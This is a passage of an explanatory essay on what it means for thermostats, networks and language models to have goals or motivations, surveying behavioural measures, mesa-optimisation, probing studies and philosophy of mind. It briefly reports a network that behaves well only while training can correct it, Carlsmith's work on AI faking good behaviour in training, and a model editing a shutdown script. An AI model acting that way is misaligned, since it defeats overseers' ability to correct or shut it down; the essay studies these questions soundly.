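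In one case, a mouse looks for cheese in a grid that has none, so searching does no better than wandering at random. In another, a stone that can't move takes the mouse's place. Rajcic and Søgaard worry that everything might then count as goal-directed towards whatever it can't affect, but they concede in a footnote that the score in such cases is 0. That seems right for the stone but less satisfactory for the mouse, which may still be searching, just as Scheffler's cat waited at an empty mousehole. An observer could detect the searching only by scoring a different variable, such as how much of the grid the mouse has explored.

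The stone scores 0 because it has no options in the model, whereas the jammed heater scores 1 bit because the model includes "off" as an option. If the observer removes "off", the heater scores 0 too. So the score depends on what the observer thinks the system could have done.

In a third case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up inside it whichever way it goes. If the model records only where the mouse ends up, the mouse's choices make no difference and the score is 0. If the model also records when the mouse gets there, a mouse that always takes the slower route could score highly.

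Rajcic and Søgaard's broader objection concerns how to specify a goal at all. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be after that piece of cheese, any cheese, some ingredient of it or just relief from hunger. Experiments like Powers's can settle some of these questions. Without the lamp beside the thermostat, the temperature of the house and that of the air around the device have the same score as goals. If the lamp makes the thermostat choose the wrong setting for the house a quarter of the time, the score for the house falls to 0.19 bits, while the score for the air around the device stays at 1 bit. But no experiment can distinguish goals that would lead to the same behaviour in all circumstances, and nobody can test every circumstance.

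In another of their cases, two mice smell the same cheese and watch each other. If they are competing, the best move for one depends on what the other will do, which depends in turn on what the other expects the first to do. The calculations soon become impractical, which is a serious obstacle to scoring AI systems that interact with people or with one another. But a quantity can be real and still be too hard to compute, so this doesn't show that the mice's goals depend on who is observing them.

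Abel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion to Rajcic and Søgaard with a different argument. They argue that an observer must choose the system's boundary, the causal variables that decide whether the system is the source of its own actions, a principle for telling meaningful goals from meaningless ones, and what counts as adapting. For example, a policy that turns the heater on whenever the room is cold is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the policy itself has to change. Without a principle for ruling out meaningless goals, we could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° has the goal of doing so, or even that a rock has the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock.

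They also point out that a goal that scores every outcome the same fits any behaviour. This is not a problem for the maximum-entropy score, because a system with that goal should act at random, and that prediction scores 0.

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a mathematical treatment of Dennett's idea, assumes that taking the stance is optional and that a given system can usually be interpreted as an agent in many ways.

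The scores can still be useful even though they are relative. Speed is also relative, yet it is a fact that a train passenger is at rest relative to the seat and moving relative to the track. Similarly, once someone has specified the variables, the options and the range of conditions, anyone who does the calculation will find that a heater with the right setting 90% of the time scores 0.53 bits. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that such scores can be useful if people state the assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

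Sutton's definition is harder to defend in this way, because it depends on the observer's knowledge and purposes. A technician who learns how the thermostat works doesn't change its behaviour, so the maximum-entropy score stays the same.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests that a true goal might keep predicting behaviour when conditions change, while a spurious one predicts it only in the conditions already observed. The lamp is one test of this. Another is opening a window in the house with the outdoor thermometer, after which the goal of 70°F stops predicting what the heater does.

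The score's dependence on the chosen variables matters more when someone uses it to decide whether an AI system is safe. If the goal concerns a variable that nobody thought to include, the score may be low however strongly the system pursues that goal. A developer who wanted a low score could also choose variables that produce one. A high score for a stated outcome is good evidence that a system pushes towards that outcome if the score stays high when conditions change, but a low score is much weaker evidence that the system has no goal.

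## Looking inside the system for the goal

A low score can't rule out a goal, so looking inside a system may be a better way to find out what its goal is. Under structural definitions, a system has a goal if something inside it represents an outcome and the system uses that representation to select its actions. Bostrom's condition that a motivation be functionally integrated with an agent's decisions is a requirement of this kind.

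The position of a thermostat's dial corresponds to 70°F and affects when the heater comes on. Whether that is enough for the thermostat to contain a goal depends on how strictly we define "represents" and "select".

### Search by an explicit objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, defines an optimiser strictly, as a system that searches internally through possibilities, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The definition depends on the algorithm the system runs, so two systems can behave identically even though only one is an optimiser.

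Hubinger and colleagues use "goal" for what a system optimises for, and "purpose" for what another process optimised it to do. A bottle cap has no goal, but it has a purpose, because its designer searched for a good way to keep water in a bottle.

The table applies the definition to several systems. Gradient descent, the usual algorithm for training neural networks, repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters in the direction that most reduces its error.

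| System | What it searches | What it scores options by | Optimiser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with a metal strip | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| Digital thermostat that stores "70" | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| Thermostat that simulates heating schedules | Schedules | Predicted distance from 70°F | Yes |
| Gradient descent | Network parameters | Training error | Yes |
| Chess program | Sequences of moves | Its evaluation of positions | Yes |
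| Network that has memorised good chess moves | Nothing | Nothing | No |

The digital thermostat stores its target as a number but still fails the test, because it only compares that number with a reading. The memorising network fails even if it plays the same moves that the chess program would choose. Hubinger and colleagues say the same of any model that learns the right output for each input separately.

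If "optimisation process" means a search of this kind, then every optimisation process has a goal by definition. But the thermostat then no longer counts as one, and neither does the program that finds the minimum of x² − 6x + 10 by dividing 6 by 2.

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo calls the definition a promising start but finds "explicitly represented" a tricky notion, since it is unclear what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. The problem arises even in simple programs, such as the square-root program described earlier, which performs gradient descent on a single number. Its code needs only the formula for the slope, 4x(x² − 2), and never has to calculate the quantity it is minimising. Ngo also objects that the definition puts gradient descent, which takes one small step after another, in the same category as a human making plans.

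Hubinger and colleagues wanted a structural definition partly so that they could ask when training would produce an optimiser. They offer a toy model. Suppose training can supply P bits of optimisation in total, and the network will face N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Giving the network a search procedure worth x bits uses up f(x) of the total. Training has to divide the rest among the N situations, while the search helps in all of them, so each situation gets:

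(P − f(x)) / N + x

Without search, each kind of situation gets P / N bits. Search is therefore worth having when N is greater than f(x) / x. If P is 1,000 bits and a 10-bit search uses 400 of them, the threshold is 40 kinds of situation. Search would reduce the bits for each kind from 100 to 70 if there were 10 kinds, and raise them from 10 to 16 if there were 100.

The model is greatly simplified, but it fits some familiar cases. A few fixed rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, whereas the strongest chess and Go programs of the time had a built-in search procedure. A thermostat faces essentially one kind of situation, so it would gain little from searching.

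### The dispute over behaviour and structure

Adam Shimi, another AI safety researcher, thinks that the definition should concern only behaviour, so two systems that behave identically should count as equally goal-directed. In an exchange with Ngo, Shimi used the example of predicting whether someone will punch you. Knowing that the person is angry helps, but if they would act the same way in every possible situation whether angry or only pretending, the difference can't matter to the prediction. Shimi cares about goals because they affect how safe and how competitive AI systems are, and both show in behaviour.

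Shimi accepts that nobody can observe a system in every possible situation, and that looking inside is the only practical way to find out how it would behave. On this view, the inside of a system is evidence about its goal but isn't part of what having the goal means.

Ngo doubts that two generally intelligent systems could behave identically without doing basically the same thinking. The exception would be an infinite table listing a response to everything, but Ngo thinks such cases shouldn't shape our concepts, just as someone building a rocket doesn't need a concept of length that works near the speed of light.

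Even a finite table quickly becomes too large to build. Suppose a thermostat takes a reading every minute and can register only five temperatures. A table with a row for every possible hour of readings would need 5⁶⁰ rows, or about 10⁴². Any real device that responds to an hour of readings has to use some shortcut, and knowing the shortcut helps us predict what the device will do after a sequence of readings that nobody has tried.

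Hubinger gives a more realistic case in an interview on the podcast AXRP. Developers train a network on small mazes, rewarding it for getting to the end, where they always put a green arrow. They then give it larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. A network that heads for the end and one that heads for the arrow behave identically in training but go to different places in the larger mazes.

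This is a strong objection to judging a network by its behaviour in training. It doesn't refute Shimi's definition, because behaviour in *every* maze would distinguish the two networks. But it makes the third part of the three-part claim less convenient, because "what a system does" has to include what it would do in situations that haven't arisen. An observer who can't create those situations has to look inside the system or guess.

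More test mazes would help with an ordinary network, but less with one that could recognise training. Hubinger describes a network that heads for the end of the maze only because it has inferred that training would otherwise change it, and that goes back to heading for arrows once training no longer corrects it.

Ngo's own account lists six abilities that make a system goal-directed, each of them a matter of degree:

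- self-awareness, or understanding that it is part of the world and affects it;
- planning, or considering many possible sequences of actions;
- consequentialism, or choosing between plans by their outcomes;
- scale, or sensitivity to effects that are distant in space or time;
- coherence, or being unified in carrying out the chosen plan;
- flexibility, or changing the plan when circumstances change.

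A calculator probably has none of these. A satellite navigation system is somewhat consequentialist, since it reroutes drivers around traffic. The thermostat has at most a little flexibility. As Kenton and colleagues point out, Ngo has a much stronger kind of agency in mind than they do. The list is more useful for deciding which machines might seek power than for finding the minimum that counts as a goal.

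Ngo also suggests that a system's goals are made out of its concepts, so they extend to new situations as those concepts do. For example, Hubinger and colleagues describe training mazes in which every door is red, so a network could learn to go to doors or to red things. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, its behaviour depends on which it learned.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* compares the two approaches. It starts from five properties that writers expect of goal-directed systems, which Shimi and co-authors identified in a literature review, and looks for a structural counterpart to each.

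| Property | In behaviour | Inside the system |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted goals | Not just any utility function counts as a goal | The part that holds the goal is fairly compact |
| Explanation | A goal helps to predict what the system does | A goal helps to predict how the system is built |
| Generalisation | It keeps pursuing the goal when its environment changes | Its optimisation process works in many environments |
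| Far-sightedness | It takes account of long-term consequences | No counterpart |
| Efficiency | It achieves the goal efficiently | It pursues the goal efficiently |

Far-sightedness has no counterpart in this account because far-sighted and short-sighted systems can have almost the same structure. A planning program may contain one number that sets how much weight it gives to future outcomes, and changing that number could turn a short-sighted system into a far-sighted one. The change would make the system more dangerous but, by this account, no more goal-directed.

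The essay conjectures that systems with goal-directed behaviour will also have goals and optimisation inside them, at least if the goals are complicated enough and the environments varied enough. The thermostat's goal is too simple for it to be a counterexample. A better candidate is a program that solves mazes using many rules of thumb, because it could behave just like one that searches for a path.

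### Clean and messy goals

Carlsmith, in a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, describes two ways a system could contain a goal. In "clean" goal-directedness, the system divides into a "goal slot" and an engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. In "messy" goal-directedness, the behaviour comes from a tangle of rules of thumb, impulses and desires that particular situations trigger, and it is hard to separate the goals from the beliefs and abilities.

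The thermostat that simulates heating schedules is clean. Someone can change its target from 70°F to 60°F in one place, and the same forecasts and search will serve the new goal. Flint calls this retargetability. A network trained to heat the same house might be messy. It could have separate mechanisms for heating before dawn, heating more when the wind rises and stopping when someone lights a fire. Together these might keep the room close to 70°F without any part of the network representing 70°F, and getting it to hold 60°F could mean changing all these mechanisms.

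Carlsmith connects messiness with being "sphex-ish", a word from the digger wasp that kept re-inspecting her burrow. Sphex-ish behaviour stops serving its apparent goal when circumstances change slightly. Humans are partly sphex-ish. You may not want a cookie until you walk past the jar and find yourself taking one, but you can also work out how to do a job you have never done.

Messiness can be an advantage. A bond trader with good instincts will often do better than one who reasons through every trade, though the same instincts might fail when trading cryptocurrency. Messiness can also make abilities depend on values. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an animal lover takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities, while a colleague enjoys the work. The animal lover will probably do the job worse, however hard he tries, because his compassion interferes.

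A system like this would probably fail Hubinger and colleagues' definition, even if it pushed towards the same outcome for years. They admit in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. Messiness would not make a system safe, since, as Carlsmith says, humans are messy and still seek power.

### Changing what an action does

Kenton and colleagues test whether a system is an agent by checking whether it would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. This doesn't require anyone to recognise a goal inside the system. They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese has a 90% chance of being on the right and is otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so 75% of the time the mouse goes the way it chose, and 25% of the time it slips the other way. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese 70% of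 the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and choosing left gets it 30% of the time.

The test goes roughly like this:

1. Change how one part of the world works, and let the system learn about the change, for example over many trials. The experimenter could put the cheese on the left 90% of the time, or make the ice so bad that the mouse slips 75% of the time. Either change makes left the better choice.
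2. See whether the policy changes.
3. Disconnect the system's action from its effects, and repeat the change. If the policy still responds, it wasn't responding for the sake of those effects.
4. To find out whether an effect matters for its own sake, disconnect it from its consequences. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice. So its position mattered only as a means.

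The thermostat fails at the second step, as the example of the cooler showed. The thermostat and its designers, taken as one system, pass because the designers would have rewired it.

The fourth step can then identify the combined system's goal. Suppose thermostats sell equally well whether or not they keep rooms at the right temperature. If the designers then stop matching the wiring to the heater, the room temperature was only a means to sales.

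The test correctly excludes a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the flow as well as anything could, but it would not adapt if someone widened the pipe. Kenton and colleagues think Orseau and colleagues' method could mistake the rock for an agent because that method considers only what a system actually does.

Although the test is about the reasons for a policy, it relies only on the system's behaviour after changes that the system can learn about, not on its internals. This makes it closer to Shimi's position than to Ngo's. The proof that the test gives the right answer assumes that agents respond perfectly to every change and that the experimenter can make any change required. A real mouse that learned slowly might therefore look less like an agent than it is.

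### Finding goals in trained networks

The structural approach is only useful for AI if someone can find the relevant structure in a trained network. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 workshop paper, proposes interventions to distinguish the mere appearance of a goal from mechanisms that "genuinely store and stabilise goal information". The natural intervention on a thermostat is to turn the dial to 60°F and see whether the room temperature follows. In a neural network, nobody knows beforehand which part to change, or whether any part stores a goal.

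Researchers usually start with a probe, a small separate model trained to predict some fact from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the activity contains the information, but not that the network uses it, so they then alter the activity and see whether the behaviour changes.

Some of the clearest results come from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error. Using probes, the experimenters could read from the network's activity where it planned to move and push the boxes. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and used what the probes had learned to shift the network's activity towards the long route. Both its internal plan and its later moves changed as they expected.

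*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examined how such a network produces its plans, and found that many of its channels, or groups of units, directly represent a tendency to move in a certain direction, soon or later. When earlier researchers showed the same kind of network the opening position ten times before it had to act, its solve rate rose by 4.7%. This is good evidence that the network uses the extra time to work something out, since a network that had only memorised good moves should gain nothing from it.

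A plan is different from the goal it serves, so a network that takes the long route may still have the goal of getting the boxes onto the marked squares. To show that they had found its goal, the experimenters would have to find what makes the network select some plans over others, change that, and see the network produce plans for a different outcome.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B navigate mazes and trained a probe to classify each square as containing the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. The probe classified about 70% of squares correctly, using the model's activity just before it began to reason. Even in the largest mazes, the predicted goal square was on average less than two steps from the actual one.

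On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal according to the decoded map, but about 87% were optimal in the real maze. Because the map predicted the moves slightly less well than the maze did, the 82.5% figure is not strong evidence that the model acts on the map. Arghal and colleagues attribute the gap partly to having reduced a blurry map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the map predicted the moves better than the maze did, but allowing more candidates also gives each move more ways to count as correct.

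Another probe tested for plans. It predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model had reasoned and 66.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. It was much worse at longer sequences, getting the first five moves all correct in at most 7.3% of cases. Guessing would do so 0.1% of the time, but that baseline is easy to beat because moves through a maze often repeat.

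Arghal and colleagues then replaced some of the model's activity with its activity on mazes where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced every layer at once, and only at the text describing the maze or immediately before the answer. Changing a single layer at the places where the probes had read the map had no effect. Replacing every layer's activity for the maze text is much like showing the model a different maze, so we can't learn much from the experiment about where the model keeps its goal, if it has one.

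*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found a similar gap between predicting a model's behaviour from its internal activity and changing that behaviour. A probe could use activity near the end of a model's reasoning to predict how consistently the model would choose the same action, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (1 would be perfect), though a baseline that used only length reached 0.64. When the experimenters pushed the activity in a direction associated with a particular action, the model switched to that action in 3.6% of cases, and a random push of the same size worked equally well.

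These failures show that finding a goal's location on a decoded map isn't enough to identify the goal. A model told to *avoid* a square would presumably also have to represent where that square was. The failures don't show that language models lack goals, because the experimenters may have changed the wrong part, or the information may be spread over too many parts for a small change to matter.

### Predictions and interpreters

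When it works, looking inside a system can let us predict how it will behave in new situations. In the earlier example, a network chose heating schedules based on the hallway thermometer's reading. An engineer who found out how the network scored schedules could predict the effect of a lamp beside that thermometer without trying one.

The engineer still has to interpret what is inside the system, and so do researchers who use probes. Arghal and colleagues' probe could find the goal square because they had chosen "goal" as one of its labels. If the model had been heading for something they hadn't labelled, the probe would not have detected it.

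Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that probing can find goals at all, because different mechanisms can implement the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to predict from a network's parameters which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance.

This is a reason not to expect one detector to work on every network, but it is weak evidence that there was nothing to find. The tasks were to sort points into two groups, which hardly counts as pursuing a goal, and the classifiers were given only lists of parameters, with no data on the networks in operation. Thermostats also vary inside. Some have a metal strip and others a chip, and an engineer can find the set point in both by looking for a different part in each.

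Rajcic and Søgaard also mention a study of mice whose brain activity tracked their progress through a task, regardless of which of several outcomes they were working towards. An experimenter who searched those brains for a representation of the outcome might have found none and wrongly concluded that the mice had no goal.

Their other objection is that a goal may depend partly on things outside the system. They imagine a mouse that is searching for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Inspecting the mouse alone would not reveal that the yellow thing is cheese. Similarly, the engineer can't tell which temperature the thermostat's dial stands for without knowing how the strip bends in warm air. With a strip made of different metals, the same dial position might hold the room at 60°F instead of 70°F.

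## Deciding whether to call the goal a motivation

If our definition of "goal" covers a thermostat, an engineer can state the thermostat's goal without mentioning a mind. Calling that goal a motivation, as Bostrom does with the final goals of far more capable machines, changes neither the thermostat's behaviour nor the engineer's predictions. But other people may conclude that the thermostat wants something and minds not getting it, because a motivated person usually does.

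### Beliefs for thermostats

The best-known dispute about using mental terms for thermostats was over belief. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) set two standards for saying that a machine believes or wants something. The description is legitimate if it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. For example, simulating a program from its complete listing might be a billion times too slow, but someone who knows roughly what the program "believes" and "wants" can predict its behaviour without a computer. McCarthy thought such descriptions were most straightforward for machines whose structure we know, like thermostats, and most useful for machines whose structure we know little about.

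McCarthy's thermostat, like the one in the example house, switches one degree either side of its setting. He ascribes three possible beliefs to it (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no beliefs to it about the weather, whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, and none about its own beliefs.

He also gives criteria for judging such a description. The beliefs should be fairly consistent, change sensibly as observations come in and, together with the goals, account for as much of the behaviour as possible. If two descriptions account for the same behaviour, the one with fewer beliefs is better, so no beliefs should be ascribed to a stone. Complexity alone doesn't justify ascribing beliefs or goals, since a car is more complex than a thermostat but it is hard to ascribe either to it.

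McCarthy admits that ascribing beliefs to a single thermostat has little benefit. But "it believes the room is too cold" applies equally to thermostats that measure temperature in quite different ways. Mental terms can also help with repairs, by distinguishing a faulty sensor from a faulty valve. When the upstairs of McCarthy's own house got too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. In fact, neither thermostat was wrong, and a controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water but "couldn't" because a valve was stuck.

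Unlike the three-part claim, McCarthy's strategy keeps mental terms in the definition of goals. He suggests treating goals as beliefs of the form "It would be good if ...", and sets the standard for belief low enough for a thermostat to meet. He also thinks behavioural definitions work badly for mental qualities, because one quality can stop another from showing. For example, politeness can stop you from saying that you think someone is thick-headed.

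McCarthy doesn't call the thermostat's goal a motivation, either. He separately discusses human-like "motivational structures", which involve things like love and hate, and says intelligent behaviour doesn't require them. His standard of legitimacy suggests a reason to distinguish the two words. If we hear that a woman is motivated to keep her house at 70°F, we expect her to turn up the heating when it gets cold, phone someone if the heater breaks and be annoyed if nobody comes. Only the first of these expectations is right for a thermostat. The word "goal" can also mislead us into expecting the phone call, but it implies less about the annoyance.

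### Searle's objection

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that running a program is never enough for understanding. Someone who knew no Chinese could answer questions in Chinese perfectly by following written rules for manipulating the symbols, without understanding a word. Searle also objected to McCarthy's claim that thermostats can be said to have beliefs. He wrote that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that implies otherwise is false.

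Searle says he is asserting this, not arguing for it, but he does offer an argument based on the purpose of a science of the mind. Such a science should explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers, and a theory can't do that if it attributes beliefs to "the hunk of metal on the wall" in the same sense as to our children. Searle thinks we talk about machines this way because our tools are extensions of our purposes. We naturally say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, but that doesn't show that the door has any knowledge.

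In a reply published the same year, *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) denied that he had ascribed beliefs to all machinery, including telephones and light switches. He argued that beliefs are worth ascribing only where they are the best way to express what somebody knows about a system. For example, if you tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace, the child will correctly predict what happens. McCarthy compared the thermostat to 0 and 1 in the number system. Nobody needs numbers to deal with an empty set or a set of one thing, but leaving out 0 and 1 would make the theory of numbers worse.

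McCarthy's reply answers the complaint that beliefs would be everywhere, and shows that a broad category needn't erase distinctions, since 0 and a million are both numbers. But somebody still has to draw the distinctions. McCarthy draws some, such as whether a machine has beliefs about its own beliefs, but says much less about Searle's demand for beliefs that can be nervous or secure, dogmatic or hesitant. And the child with the candle could make the same prediction after hearing that the thermostat switches the furnace off when it gets warm.

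Searle's objection barely weakens a broad definition of "goal", because such a definition doesn't have to explain what is special about minds. Physicists don't need a concept of mass that separates people from rocks. But the objection becomes relevant again if someone calls the goal a motivation, because a science of the mind is supposed to explain motivation.

### What psychologists mean by "motivation"

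*A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior* (Murayama and Jach, 2025) gives a common psychological definition of motivation as what energises and directs behaviour. Psychologists usually call the energising part needs or motives, and the directing part goals or values. Many of them regard the energising part as the defining one, and using "motivation" to mean only "goal" leaves it out.

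The thermostat's dial directs its behaviour, but it is harder to say what energises it. Fuel provides the heat, but psychologists use "energise" to mean making an animal or person start acting, and we usually expect a hungrier animal to work harder for food. The heater in the example house adds 10°F an hour whether the room is at 68°F or 40°F, so it runs longer in the colder room but no harder. A heater whose output rose with the gap between the room's temperature and the dial setting would give the system something a bit more like strength of motivation.

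Murayama and Jach argue that many of the motivations in psychology are black boxes, so psychologists may not have in mind a well-understood process that machines lack. Their main example is the "need for competence", a basic need to master the environment. Psychologists use it to explain why monkeys work at puzzles and why people spend years learning things that don't help them get food, without specifying what the need is or how it produces the behaviour.

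Murayama and Jach deny that it is circular to infer a need from behaviour and then use the need to explain that behaviour. Supposing that people have a need for competence lets us predict kinds of exploring and learning that weren't among the original observations. They worry instead that a label so useful for prediction will make people stop looking for the mechanism.

The lack of a mechanism also makes it hard to tell what a motivation includes. Suppose researchers use survey data to estimate how much satisfying the need for competence improves pupils' results in a maths exam. They might want to compare pupils with equal self-esteem. But if self-esteem is part of feeling competent, this comparison removes some of the effect they are trying to measure, and they can't tell from the definition whether self-esteem is included.

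Turning a thermostat's dial changes its goal and leaves the rest of the device unchanged. Nobody has found an equivalent of the dial in a large language model. Saying that a model edits a shutdown script because it is "motivated to survive" is therefore like explaining puzzle-solving by a need for competence. The description may help predict what the model does next, but it doesn't explain what produced the behaviour.

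Murayama and Jach propose that motivation at this level isn't a single cause. They ask us to consider a robot that takes in information, combines it with what it has stored and picks an action. People also work this way, but they have feelings too, and they notice regularities in their own feelings and behaviour and group them together as "motivation". If this is right, to find out whether a machine has a motivation we would have to ask which of the processes behind human motivation it shares, rather than look for one extra part.

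Biologists have a similar dispute about "agency". *Biological agency*, a paper in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, argues that feedback mechanisms which evolved by natural selection explain everything that agency is supposed to explain. *Mind Everywhere* defends describing groups of cells as goal-directed, but denies that cells have goals in the way humans do. These positions conflict only if the goal is supposed to be a cause in addition to the feedback, rather than a short description of what the feedback achieves.

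### Needs, feelings and caring

Some philosophers think a machine can have a goal but no motivation, because it doesn't care whether it reaches the goal. In a 2018 lecture, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden argued that robots won't take over the world, because no computer has motives as human beings do. The philosophy blog Conscious Entities agrees that no current computer has anything quite like human motivation, but doubts that Boden has shown why none could. Boden's case seems to rest largely on social factors, but a child who grew up alone would presumably still have motives, and computers can interact with people and with each other.

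Needs may be a better place to draw the line. Something needs whatever it can't keep working without. The thermostat's needs have nothing to do with its goal. It doesn't need a room at 70°F, because it would work just as well if the room stayed at 60°F for years. It does need electricity to switch the heater, but it does nothing to get any. A person looking for food, by contrast, has a goal because of a need.

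This distinction excludes the thermostat but not all machines. One of the blog's readers argued that a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that looks for a power outlet when its battery runs low, has something exactly analogous to hunger. Another replied that the Roomba is a clever arrangement of switches, like a thermostat, and "wants" power only metaphorically. But whether or not the Roomba wants power, it does need it, because it stops without it. Anyone who still thinks it has no motivation must require something more than a need, probably a feeling.

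Requiring feeling fits ordinary usage, but it leads to a dilemma that Conscious Entities describes. If the feeling of hunger helps to cause eating, then it is part of the natural chain of causes, and a machine could in principle have a counterpart. If it doesn't, it is hard to see how it could be the source of anyone's motivation. Someone who requires feeling therefore can't assume that machines will never meet the requirement, although the dilemma doesn't show that any machine has feelings.

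Another reader proposed a kind of caring that can be defined without mentioning feeling, as comparing goals with one another. The digger wasp that keeps re-inspecting her burrow doesn't care in this sense, because she follows one routine while her young go unfed. Mammals often do compare goals, and so did the upgraded thermostat that gave up points for temperature to avoid a penalty for blocking its switch. The ordinary thermostat can't, because it has only one goal.

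A machine can be dangerous whether or not we call its goal a motivation. Conscious Entities gives the example of a self-driving car that might meet its built-in goal of not colliding with other vehicles by forcing them all off the road, without caring about anything. A reader cited the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that asking whether machines can think is about as relevant as asking whether submarines can swim, and added that a submarine can still sink your boat.

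This seems a decisive reply to the argument that machines are harmless because they don't care, but it is less useful for deciding how dangerous a particular machine is. A feeling of fear might make an animal avoid many different threats that nobody had trained it to avoid, while a system with neither fear nor anything that does the same job might avoid none of them. The processes that make up motivation in humans therefore matter for predicting what a system will do, but only because of their effects on its behaviour.

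### Wanting as a structure

The biologist Daniel McShea also thinks that wanting requires more than computing, but his account doesn't require life or consciousness. In *Machine wanting* (2013), he argues that wants are physical things or events, while logic deals in propositions. No chain of logic can end in a want, so a machine that ran on pure logic would never want anything, and nothing would motivate it or direct it towards a goal.

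The premise is true of proofs. From "the room is at 60°F" and "the room should be at 70°F", we can derive the proposition that the heater should be on, but deriving it doesn't turn the heater on. When a working digital thermostat compares two numbers, though, the result is a voltage, which closes a switch. So the argument excludes an abstract program that nobody runs, but it is less clear that it excludes any actual machine.

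McShea proposes that all goal-directed systems have a nested structure, in which a small thing moves within a larger field that contains and directs it. The small thing is independent enough to stray, and the field brings it back. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), which applies the same theory, gives the example of a beetle that steers by polarised light. The theory uses Nagel's two marks of goal-directed behaviour, persistence and plasticity, and explicitly doesn't require "intentionality", meaning thoughts that are about something. In humans, McShea suggests, the field may be made of neural activity, with the mechanism that produces behaviour inside it.

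The thermostat fits this picture awkwardly. It is a small device inside a large body of air, and the air's temperature controls its switch. But the device stays on the wall, while the temperature, which is the supposed field, strays and returns. The program that looks for the square root of 2 arguably fits better. Its current guess is like a small thing on a large landscape. The slope pushes it downhill, and it usually returns if someone overwrites it. No physical field surrounds the guess, but McShea allows that the containment can be virtual. He suspects, though, that goal-direction works better when the containment is also physical, and that machines may need a new kind of hardware for it.

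McShea treats motivation and goal-directedness as going together, which is close to the first part of the three-part claim. The disagreement is over which systems qualify. If virtual containment is enough, many optimisation algorithms may qualify, and the theory is then a weaker objection to the broad definition than it first appears.

### A thermostat in and a language model out

In *Agency and Intentionality* (2025), the psychologist Michael Tomasello starts from the kind of loop that Rosenblueth and colleagues described. He writes that nature can't prepare organisms for every contingency, so it builds some as feedback control systems that pursue goals, decide how best to pursue them in the current situation and monitor how well the behaviour is working. emptywheel's *Free Will Agency and Evolution* (2023), a reader's account of Tomasello's book on agency, explains the idea with a thermostat,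 which has a goal and a sensor.

Tomasello (2025), in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, recommends that AI researchers study how agency evolved. He writes that animals on the line leading to humans had a series of distinct and increasingly complex architectures for agency. Orange Pill Wiki's *Goal-Directed Agency*, an online summary of his views, reports the conclusion that a thermostat is an agent but a language model is not, because the thermostat has a closed loop connecting perception, a goal and action. A language model can be much more sophisticated than a thermostat and still lack such a loop.

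The summary probably overstates how much the thermostat has in common with Tomasello's agents. His agents make informed decisions about how to pursue their goals, and a thermostat with one heater has no such decision to make. In emptywheel's account, Tomasello also locates the feedback mechanism in the brain and treats agency as a product of evolution. All this is consistent with the thermostat having the basic organisation of an agent without being a psychological agent.

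Whether a language model has the loop depends on what people connect it to, as with the model that answered questions about heating a house. Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, object on separate grounds to treating language models as agents rather than as models. But many language models now run inside software that carries out their commands and returns the results. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes these systems as the reverse of brains, which developed to control bodies and gained the ability to predict as a by-product. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then add tools so that it can control things.

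That difference in origin may affect the system. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts a bottleneck between the model and the software around it, because control has to pass between them. But the feedback loop exists, so a test based on feedback should count the model and software together as goal-directed, even if it excludes the model alone.

### Other words for it

*Not a Goal. A Goal-like behavior*, a 2026 post about language models, proposes adding "-like" to all mental terms, such as "goal" and "deception". Writers could then describe a model's behaviour as goal-like or deception-like without implying that the model experiences anything. The post argues that goals and goal-like behaviour have nearly identical effects, and that attempts to make AI safe should target those effects.

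A commenter asked when a writer may leave out the "-like". Nobody says that a bird exhibited egg-laying-like behaviour, or that a bomb exhibited explosion-like behaviour. The author's original answer depended on where the behaviour came from, but the author conceded that this didn't work even for a calculator. The revised answer was to use the qualifier when a system lacks either the proven capacity that the ordinary word implies or a hidden, lasting memory that it can retrieve and change. Another commenter objected that the leading language models already pass both tests. The author disagreed and said the boundary was meant to be fuzzy and hard to cross.

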